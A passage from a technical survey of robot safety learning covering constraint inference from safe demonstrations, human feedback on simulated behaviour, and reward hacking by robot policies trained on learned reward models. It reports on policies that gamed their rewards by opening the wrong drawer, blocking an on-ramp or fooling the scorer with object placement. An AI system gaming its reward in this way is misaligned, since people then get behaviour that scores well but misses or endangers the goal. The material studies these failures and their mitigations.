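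The proof begins by showing that "stay out of the failure set" and "stay out of the unsafe set" are equivalent instructions. An expert who never crashes has never entered the unsafe set, because a crash is inevitable from every state in it. Conversely, an expert who stays out of the unsafe set never crashes, because the unsafe set includes the failure set. The two instructions therefore have the same best policies, so safe demonstrations can't show which one the expert had in mind.

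The rest of the proof concerns the classifier. Both the learner and the expert receive a bonus for varied behaviour. In the first round, with nothing forbidden, the learner visits every state with some positive frequency $\rho_L(s)$. The expert's frequency $\rho_E(s)$ is zero inside the unsafe set and, because of the bonus, positive everywhere else. The best possible classifier gives each state the value

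$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

This is finite wherever the expert sometimes goes and infinite wherever the expert never goes, so the infinite values mark exactly the unsafe set.

The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state, which rules out safe actions that the expert never tried. Qadri and colleagues concede that this is hard to guarantee in practice, though demonstrations of many tasks cover more of the space. The proof also assumes that an expert who enters the unsafe set is certain to crash, but the set's definition makes a crash certain only under the worst disturbance that the analysis allows. Under a milder disturbance, the expert might cross part of the unsafe set unharmed, and the learner would then count that part as safe.

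In an experiment by Qadri and colleagues, a simulated car had to reach various goals without hitting a round obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. The demonstrations covered about 200 pairs of starting points and goals and came from trained policies that knew where the obstacle was. The researchers compared the learned constraints with unsafe sets computed from the car's equations of motion. The constraints looked similar to the computed sets for both versions, and the unsafe region was larger for the less agile car. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations did not cover well.

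For the agile car, the unsafe set was hardly larger than the obstacle, because the car could turn away at the last moment. Qadri and colleagues think this is why earlier work, which often used agile systems, seemed to show that the method recovers the failure set.

### Using the constraint on another robot

Because the unsafe set depends on how a robot moves, a constraint learned from one robot may be wrong for another. For example, if two vehicles drive towards a wall at 10 m/s, one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs $10^2/(2\cdot 8)=6.25$ metres to stop, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres. At this speed, a constraint learned from the first vehicle forbids only the last 6.25 metres before the wall, so it would allow the second vehicle to get too close to stop in time.

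Suppose the second vehicle checks this constraint at each moment and brakes only when it reaches the forbidden region. It then hits the wall at about 7 m/s. At 8 metres from the wall, the vehicle still satisfies the constraint, although it can no longer avoid the crash.

The result is different if the second vehicle plans ahead using a correct model of its own brakes. To stay out of the forbidden region until it stops, it has to start braking 12.5 metres from the wall, which is the correct distance. Qadri and colleagues analyse transfer for robots that plan in this way and find that the usual danger is excessive caution. For example, if the first vehicle uses a constraint learned from the second, it has to keep 12.5 metres away at 10 m/s, although half that distance would be enough.

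They suggest learning constraints from robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids, which would give a set closer to the failure set. For the two vehicles, this set would still include the 6.25 metres that the vehicle with better brakes needs to stop, so the approach needs at least one very agile robot.

The same problem could arise when a robot learns from people. A constraint learned from watching cooks reflects how fast a human wrist can right a tilting pot. A monitor based on that constraint would react too late for a robot with a slower wrist. Demonstrations in which a person steers the robot itself avoid this mismatch, at least for that robot.

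### Learning without unsafe examples

The game has a practical drawback because its first player must try high-reward behaviour that may break the constraint. Some methods avoid such trials by learning from a fixed dataset, but the dataset usually includes runs that may contain violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its method, CF-KKT, first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random changes to the actions, and predicts what would have happened. If the altered stretch would have earned more reward than the original, the method treats it as a violation.

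A short stretch can look good only because it leaves the robot in a bad position, so the comparison includes an estimate of the reward still to come. For a stretch of $H$ steps with actions $u$,

$$J(u)=r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}+\gamma^H V^*(x_H)$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $V^*(x_H)$ is the most reward that the robot can still collect from the final state $x_H$ without breaking the constraint. Zhang and colleagues prove that if $J(u)$ is greater than the expert's value, the altered stretch breaks the constraint at some step. If it didn't, the robot could follow it and then continue in the best permitted way, which would beat the expert without breaking the constraint. That is impossible, because the proof assumes that the expert is optimal.

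The proof also requires exact knowledge of the robot's dynamics and of $V^*$, but CF-KKT estimates both. The proof shows only that at least one step is a violation, whereas training raises the constraint's average value over all the steps. Zhang and colleagues justify this by reporting that a large share of the states in the selected stretches are actually unsafe. A second part of the training uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations that hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, if the expert could gain reward by moving in some direction but doesn't, a constraint must be preventing it.

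The method recovered forbidden regions in four simulated mazes much better than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe runs. The overlap between the learned and true regions (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot violated the constraints 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from the controller cutting corners, since the robot violated the constraints up to 6% of the time even when the planner had the true map.

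On five simulated walking and running robots, policies trained with the learned constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than with ICSDICE. One ant-like robot had 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps instead of 87.5, but a hopping robot still had 17.6.

When the learner knew the form of the constraint, a single demonstration was often enough. A running robot had to stay in front of position −3.0, and the method put the boundary at −2.98. For an ant-like robot with the same boundary, the estimate was −2.05, probably because its demonstrations were further from optimal. That error is on the cautious side, whereas ICSDICE's estimate of −3.99 would have allowed the same robot almost a full unit past the true boundary. All these results assume that the learner knows the task reward, which would have to be guessed if the demonstrator were a cook in a kitchen.

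### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A robot can also learn to act safely without inferring the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that estimates how likely each state is to come from the demonstrations. The robot receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state at the value of a demonstrated state.

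SafeQIL judges each state separately to prevent excessive caution. Some earlier methods multiply the safety estimates for all the steps of a run. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 37%, and a single unfamiliar step can make the whole run look unsafe. SafeQIL instead gives the robot a reason to return to familiar states.

Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that no action in an unfamiliar state has a higher value than the demonstrated actions if each state is classed as either safe or unsafe. Their algorithm instead expresses safety as a probability, and they note that the result is not guaranteed in that case. They tested it on four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. Each cell shows the average reward, then the average safety cost per run.

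| Task | Task reward only | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 27.47; 49.15 | 5.27; 34.22 | 11.39; 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.81; 392.20 | 27.06; 29.28 | 24.28; 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.49; 299.27 | −3.81; 70.11 | 14.11; 0 |
| Push an object | 1.50; 245.36 | −0.62; 57.20 | 7.46; 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with training on the task reward alone. But the people it learned from committed no violations, and they earned more reward on three of the four tasks. The algorithm also learns partly by trial and error, so it can violate constraints during training.

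An earlier method by the same researchers, presented in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), stays even closer to the demonstrations. It maximises the task reward while limiting how far the policy may differ from the demonstrator's. Neither method distinguishes forbidden actions from untried ones, which makes both safer in unfamiliar situations but can also stop the robot from doing anything useful there.

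### Judging imagined behaviour

Safe demonstrations contain no examples of harm, and collecting real ones means causing it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose asking people about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator from recordings of the robot's environment. It then searches the simulator for behaviour $\tau$ that would be informative to ask about:

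$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big]$$

Here $J$ measures how useful the question is, $p$ is the probability of the behaviour according to the simulator, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the behaviour must be.

ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. The first selects behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and the second selects behaviour unlike anything already labelled. The third selects the behaviour that the reward model rates most highly. If a person judges this behaviour to be bad, their label corrects an error that the robot would otherwise have exploited. The fourth selects the lowest-rated behaviour, which provides examples of danger. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The robot acts in the real environment only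 after that, using the simulator to plan ahead.

In one experiment, a robot had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started near the goal during training, so methods that learned from its actual behaviour got no data about the trap. During testing, it started near the trap. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state and that the robot never entered the trap, whereas robots trained with the other methods failed 75% of the time. But the researchers had programmed the simulator for this task by hand, ReQueST could request labels for any position directly, and those labels came from a program with access to the right answers. When the robot started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

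In the other main test, a car-racing game, ReQueST had to learn its simulator. Questions about the lowest-rated behaviour were the most useful there, because without them the training data contained few examples of driving off the road. The reward model still put safety and progress on one scale. The car earned 10 points for a new patch of road and lost 1 for each step off the road, so it could gain points by cutting across the grass.

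Learning the simulator can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of random actions, some of which may be unsafe. They argue that one simulator can serve many later tasks, and that recordings of safe experts could replace the random actions.

### From simulated users to real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people. The team trained the learned simulator on recordings of twenty contractors, who spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid its hazards. Contractors spent another ten hours judging clips generated by the simulator. For each clip, they drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near a hazard.

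In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. A standard reinforcement learning agent eventually ate all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the contractors. Removing those mistakes from the simulator's training data did not noticeably change the agent's safety. The agent still relied partly on a hand-written rule that gave it a bonus when an apple disappeared at close range, because otherwise it would have earned the most by standing next to an apple.

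In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) criticise ReQueST because searching for questions to ask the person takes a lot of computation and keeps them waiting. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives in the learned simulator for a few minutes, including some crashes. The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice.

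The reason a person gives for rejecting a clip changes the training label. In the researchers' example, the target probability is 1 if the rejected clip was unsafe and 0.75 if it was merely worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in utility of about 1.1, while a target of 1 sets no limit on the difference, so safety gets more weight than ordinary preferences. In experiments with real users on a car-racing game, adding such reasons could make driving significantly safer in the respects users had named, but it sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

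### What the simulator has to get right

People can only judge what the simulator shows them. In the arena used by Rahtz and colleagues, an agent approaches the edge gradually, and people can mark the states near it as bad. The researchers also give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the gripper opens, and then it is almost immediately too late. A simulator trained only on careful handling has no examples of a cup falling, so it may not predict that opening the gripper drops the cup. They suggest training on similar low-stakes accidents, such as dropping plastic cups, and hoping that the simulator generalises.

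Current simulators also reproduce fine detail poorly. In *WAtcher*'s tests on data from real robots, the predicted frames preserved the scene layout and arm position 0.13 seconds ahead but blurred beyond about 0.3 seconds. A pot moving at half a metre per second travels 15 cm in 0.3 seconds. The planner in Rahtz and colleagues' arena planned about 1.7 seconds ahead.

Some newer systems need less human feedback. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, people only label images as failures or safe states, and the system computes the rest of the unsafe set in the learned simulator. This avoids part of the transfer problem, because spilled soup is a failure whichever robot spills it, and each robot can use a simulator of its own movements. But errors in the simulator then directly affect the unsafe set. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that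 a simulator may predict harmless outcomes for dangerous actions, which delays the safety filter's response. It proposes comparing predictions with what happens and making the filter more conservative when the errors grow.

That correction depends on whether the simulator's internal summary of the scene contains the relevant facts. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines cases where a safe state and an unsafe one have the same summary. If the summary omits whether the pot is full, the filter has to treat a full pot and an empty one alike, either forbidding quick movements with both or allowing them with both.

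## What happens when a robot optimises an imperfect reward

Tests on stored videos measure how well a reward model judges the behaviour in those videos. Training a policy on the model's rewards then pushes the policy towards behaviour that the model overrates, even if such behaviour was rare in the test videos. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving the intended goal. It can happen with a reward model that passed its accuracy test, and it can be hard to notice because the robot may also get better at its task.

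### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most other failures, the robot made little progress on anything.

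The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The team then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, changing only the reward. One reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the video. Another was the grade from the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. A third followed Robometer's published recipe, which penalises every step, rewards predicted progress and stops the run when the estimated success probability passes 0.6. The control was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

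The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points. The last column includes successful runs in which the robot also opened the upper drawer.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | All runs that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
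| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The success rate rose from 17% to 27% under Robometer, so that measure alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-object failures. In the control, the same policy and training method learned the task with hardly any such increase, so the learned reward must be responsible. The difference between Robometer and the control was 9.2 points (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). The published recipe did no better, probably because its test for success is unreliable here. In a related experiment on the same task, that test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

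The extra wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that had previously achieved nothing. In a second study with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared results from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Across five training runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

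The team also built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm without further training. Each percentage comes from 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two kinds of training could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points, but all three Robometer policies had more of these failures than any of the three policies trained on true completion.

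Choosing the wrong object is harmless when a robot opens the wrong drawer, but dangerous when it lifts a pan of hot oil instead of the pot it was asked for.

### Why the accuracy test looked good

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer achieved 0.850, where guessing would give 0.5. But this figure averages over two kinds of failure. If $A_{SW}$ is the accuracy against wrong-object failures, $A_{SN}$ the accuracy against other failures, and $\lambda$ the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

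$$A=\lambda A_{SW}+(1-\lambda)A_{SN}$$

Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, so $\lambda\approx0.17$. Robometer's accuracy was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against the wrong-object ones, which gives an overall accuracy of $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914\approx0.85$. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall accuracy would still have been about 0.76.

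Luo and colleagues also rescored 3,584 stored runs with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the average scores fell below 0.02, so Robometer's scores depended on the type of task. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.602, so Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but not whether it was the one in the instruction.

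### How optimisation reweights behaviour

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes became more frequent. Suppose the starting policy produces run $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the run's score is $r_i$. Training looks for new probabilities $p_i$ that give a high average score without moving too far from the old ones:

$$\max_p\;\sum_i p_i r_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old, and $\beta$ sets the price of that difference. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one run to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to each $p_i$ must therefore equal the same constant $\mu$:

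$$r_i-\beta\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\beta=\mu\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

Optimisation multiplies each run's probability by the exponential of its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The strength of the optimisation is $1/\beta$.

In the drawer task, the starting shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures. Robometer's mean scores for them were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18. As a simplification, give every run the mean score of its group. At strength $1/\beta=1$, the three weights are

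$$0.172\,e^{0.64}\approx0.326,\qquad 0.141\,e^{0.61}\approx0.260,\qquad 0.687\,e^{0.18}\approx0.822$$

Dividing by their sum, 1.408, gives about 23% successes, 18% wrong-object failures and 58% other failures. At strength 8, successes would be 57% and wrong-object failures 37%.

Successes have the higher score throughout, yet wrong-object failures still multiply, because they only have to beat the average run. For weak optimisation, the formula gives the initial growth rate of any group $c$ as

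$$\frac{d\log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\bar r_c-\bar r$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the group's mean score and $\bar r$ the mean of all runs. Here $\bar r$ is 0.32, so wrong-object failures start 0.29 above it and successes 0.32 above it.

Luo and colleagues made a more realistic calculation by reweighting the 512 runs using their actual scores, with the strength of the reweighting chosen to match the measured rise in the average score. It predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Across eight training runs with Robometer, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The calculation correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures, possibly because reweighting can only redistribute existing behaviour, while training also creates new behaviour.

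Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. In the second drawer study, the average score across all the collected runs was 0.70 for wrong-object failures and 0.65 for successes. With scores like these, enough optimisation will replace successes with wrong-object failures, lowering the success rate. This is the more familiar form of reward hacking and the easier one to detect. Stopping early doesn't avoid the problem, because wrong-object failures had already increased by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training.

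### A check before training

The growth condition depends only on how the reward model scores the starting policy's runs, so engineers can check it before training. They run the starting policy, label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the runs with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common.

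In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes.

Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that a near-red decoy in the higher-scoring position would cause a problem and that swapping the two cubes would fix it. They also predicted no problem in a third arrangement, where the decoy stood in that position but was blue in half of the runs. In the first arrangement, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, training reduced them from 18% to zero and raised success to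 more than 80%.

The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. It needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It works without a simulator because a person can label the videos. On the physical arm, the starting policy's wrong-object failures had a mean score of 0.59, compared with an overall mean of 0.10.

But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the check is hard to apply to safety. Someone has to define the dangerous outcome in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to measure. A hazard that occurs in one run in a thousand has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 512 runs.

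### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward without labelling any runs. After each simulated run, they restored the recorded scene, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed the arm in front of the drawers, with both the middle and upper drawers closed.

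This correction lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and only slightly lowered the mean score of successes. After training on the corrected reward, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as after training on true completion. On the physical arm, these policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% without the correction, and the success rate was similar.

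Three simpler corrections failed. Rendering the images again without moving anything did not fix the problem. Giving a score of zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than a millimetre was far too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes, whereas the original score had slightly favoured successes.

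The repair has a serious gap as a safety measure because it removes the reward for moving the wrong object but adds no penalty. If a kitchen robot knocked over a bowl while carrying the pot, the procedure would set the bowl upright again before the reward model scored the scene. The drawer results show a mild version of this. The share of all runs, successful or not, that opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 points, close to the 5.0-point rise under true completion, which doesn't depend on the upper drawer either.

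### False success and weak signals

The policies in these experiments could already do the task some of the time. A policy that starts with random movements tries a much wider range of behaviour, so it has more chances to find errors in the reward. Schroeder and colleagues trained such policies on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with a learned score as the only reward. Their model, SOLE-R1, writes out its reasoning before each progress estimate. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven tasks for GPT-5 and five for Gemini 3 Pro. Policies trained with Robometer almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks.

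Scores on recorded videos put the models in a different order. On RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark of real robot videos described earlier, Liang and colleagues measured how well each model's final scores ranked finished runs, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect ranking. Robometer scored 0.473 and SOLE-R1 scored 0.196. This contrast is at best weak evidence, because the two tests used different robots and tasks, and SOLE-R1's developers ran the training comparison themselves. Still, like the drawer result, it suggests that ranking finished runs and withstanding optimisation are different abilities.

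Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success, as scored by each reward model, with the robot's true success. This distinguished two kinds of failed training. In reward hacking, perceived success was high but true success was low. With a weak signal, both were low because the score was too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly through reward hacking, and SOLE-R1 mostly through weak signals.

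The team also read through 100 rollouts and assigned each failure a main cause. With so few rollouts, the percentages are rough.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a success that did not happen | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missing a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear view of an object's state | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
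| Mistaking closeness or alignment for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

When reward models wrongly detected success, they had often classified a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper near an object as grasping it. Policies then learned to arrange objects or the camera in ways that caused these errors.

The training data affected which kind of failure was more common. When the researchers removed the simulated runs that contained real mistakes and kept only expert runs and reversed videos, reward hacking increased substantially. Reversed videos, the easiest bad examples to produce, were therefore not an adequate substitute for real mistakes. Removing the written reasoning mainly weakened the reward signal.

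When a robot is learning a task, a weak reward signal is less harmful than reward hacking because the robot merely stays incompetent, but for a safety constraint it can be just as bad. If the score doesn't change when the pot brushes against someone's arm, the score doesn't train the policy to avoid that contact, and brief contacts were the events SOLE-R1 missed most often. Schroeder and colleagues say that SOLE-R1 cannot replace a robot's safety mechanisms and that physical robots need external constraints, monitoring and validation.

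### Limiting how far behaviour can move

Reward models can fail on behaviour unlike what people tested them on, so one remedy is to keep the robot close to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove how much protection this gives. The robot optimises a proxy $\tilde R$ in place of the true reward $R$, which people care about but cannot write down. The proxy has correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions of a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as one trained on human demonstrations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

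Let $J$ be a policy's average reward per step, with later steps counting less, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then any policy $\pi$ that visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

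$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the reference policy's share. The divergence $\chi^2$ is zero if the two policies behave identically and large if the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely did. The true reward is certain to improve if the gain in the proxy is larger than the square-root term.

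A rare hazard shows how little a high correlation can mean. Suppose the proxy measures everything about the task correctly except for a scald, which happens on 1 step in 10,000 under the reference policy and costs ten standard deviations of the ordinary reward. If scalds are unrelated to the rest of the reward, they add $0.0001\times10^2=0.01$ to its variance, in units of the ordinary variance. The correlation is then

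$$r\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.01}}\approx0.995$$

Most engineers would be very pleased with a correlation of 0.995. A sample of 10,000 recorded steps also has a 37% chance of containing no scalds, which would make the proxy look perfect.

Now suppose that training leads the robot to scald someone on 1 step in 10, and nothing else changes. The divergence is $\chi^2\approx0.1^2/0.0001=100$, and the square-root term is $\sqrt{0.0099\times100}\approx0.99$. The actual loss is $10\times0.1$, or about one standard deviation per step, so the bound is almost exact here. Subtracting the square-root term from the proxy would strongly discourage this behaviour, even if the designer did not know what a scald is.

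The protection is much weaker against smaller increases. If scalds rise from 1 step in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, $\chi^2$ is only about 0.008 and the square-root term about 0.009, so a proxy gain of 0.01 standard deviations would outweigh that term. The theorem would then correctly guarantee that the true reward has improved, even though scalds are ten times as frequent, because progress can offset the reward lost to scalds. It therefore cannot enforce a constraint, for the same reason that a finite penalty often cannot.

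The type of distance also matters. Training methods for language models usually limit how much the policy's choice of action may change in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit of this kind can give a similar guarantee when actions have lasting effects, because small changes accumulate. An arm that moves one millimetre closer to a person at every step is ten centimetres closer after 100 steps. In the drawer experiment, training on Robometer and training on true completion changed the starting policy's actions by almost the same amount, but only the Robometer policies had many more wrong-object failures.

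Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five simulated settings, none with a robot arm. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to raise it by blocking a motorway's on-ramp. In another setting, a program controlled a diabetic patient's insulin, and the proxy prioritised saving money. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without limits lowered it to −599.0. Limiting changes in actions gave −73.4 at best, about the same as the reference policy, while limiting changes in both states and actions gave −47.6. Training on the true reward gave −43.4. The results with limits use the penalty strength that produced the best true reward, which a designer would not normally know.

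### Preparing for the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this approach. Instead of trusting one proxy and adding a penalty for distance, they consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these functions. If $g$ is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, the worst case works out as

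$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

This bound is tighter than the earlier one. For example, with $r=0.5$, $g=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, it limits the fall in true reward to 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 under the earlier theorem.

In the same kinds of simulation, policies trained this way had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Part of the improvement came from better estimates of $\chi^2$, which both methods make with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so policies still reached states that the reference policy had never visited. Training it longer greatly reduced such visits even without the new objective. In two of the settings the network detected no unfamiliar states,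 either because there were none or because it missed them.

The correlation does not constrain the true reward in unfamiliar states, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues call for more reliable ways of handling these states. They also say there is no principled method for choosing $r$; they tried several values for each task and settled on ones from 0.3 to 0.9. In the scalding example, using the measured value of 0.995 would produce very little caution, while a value of 0.4 would make the robot cautious about every departure from the reference policy, dangerous or not.

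A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance. It computes which weights would be worst for the trained policy, and engineers can use these to find weaknesses in the proxy. But its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the known set, which would include any unforeseen hazard.

### Choosing among a few plans

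A robot can also use the reward model only to pick the best of $K$ plans that a fixed policy proposes. Choosing the highest score is still a form of optimisation, but a limited one. If a fraction $q$ of the policy's plans are hazardous and the $K$ plans are independent samples, the robot can choose a hazardous plan only if at least one of them is hazardous:

$$P(\text{hazardous plan chosen})\le1-(1-q)^K\le Kq$$

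If a robot chooses among eight plans and 1 plan in 10,000 is hazardous, even the worst possible reward model cannot raise the rate of hazardous choices above 8 in 10,000, a bound that does not apply to training. The same reasoning limits the divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem to $K-1$ for a single choice.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the more optimisation pressure a reward model is under, the more accurate it needs to be. Choosing once among a few plans puts little pressure on it, but common errors can still do a lot of damage. In the drawer task, suppose successes and wrong-object failures tie and both score higher than every other failure, which is roughly in line with Robometer's scores. With four candidate plans, at least one would be a success or a wrong-object failure 78% of the time. The robot would then succeed in about 43% of runs instead of 17% but, as with training,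 it would also open the wrong drawer more often, in about 35% of runs instead of 14%.

Failed runs can also score higher than successful ones, rather than tying with them. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs, out of 20,992, were wrong-object failures. On RRM-Bench-1K, by contrast, every run in the top tenth of Robometer's ranking was fully complete. Selecting the highest-scoring runs may therefore work well on one set of tasks but not on another, particularly when several similar objects are in view.

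Luo and colleagues trained a small selector to choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, which their unchanged policy turned into movements. In one run with Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on true completion with the same 24 options achieved 54 successes and one wrong-object failure, so good options were available, but the learned reward led the selector to choose worse ones. The selector learned from many attempts which option scored best, so it optimised the reward more strongly than a robot that compares a few new plans once.

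Repeated choices also weaken the limit. In the example with eight plans, a robot that replans 100 times during a task could select a hazardous plan in up to about 8% of runs, compared with 1% if it chose at random. Each choice affects which states the robot reaches next, and in some of them a larger share of the proposed plans may be hazardous. If the pot is already close to someone's arm, perhaps half of the plans would make the pot touch the arm.

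Good overall performance is weak evidence that the reward model is choosing well. Liang and colleagues point out that a weak reward model can go unnoticed when most of the candidate plans are good. If 99% of the proposed plans are safe, picking one at random is safe 99% of the time. A fair test compares the model's choices with random choices from the same pool, in situations where some of the plans are dangerous.

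## Hand-specified constraints, their guarantees and their failures

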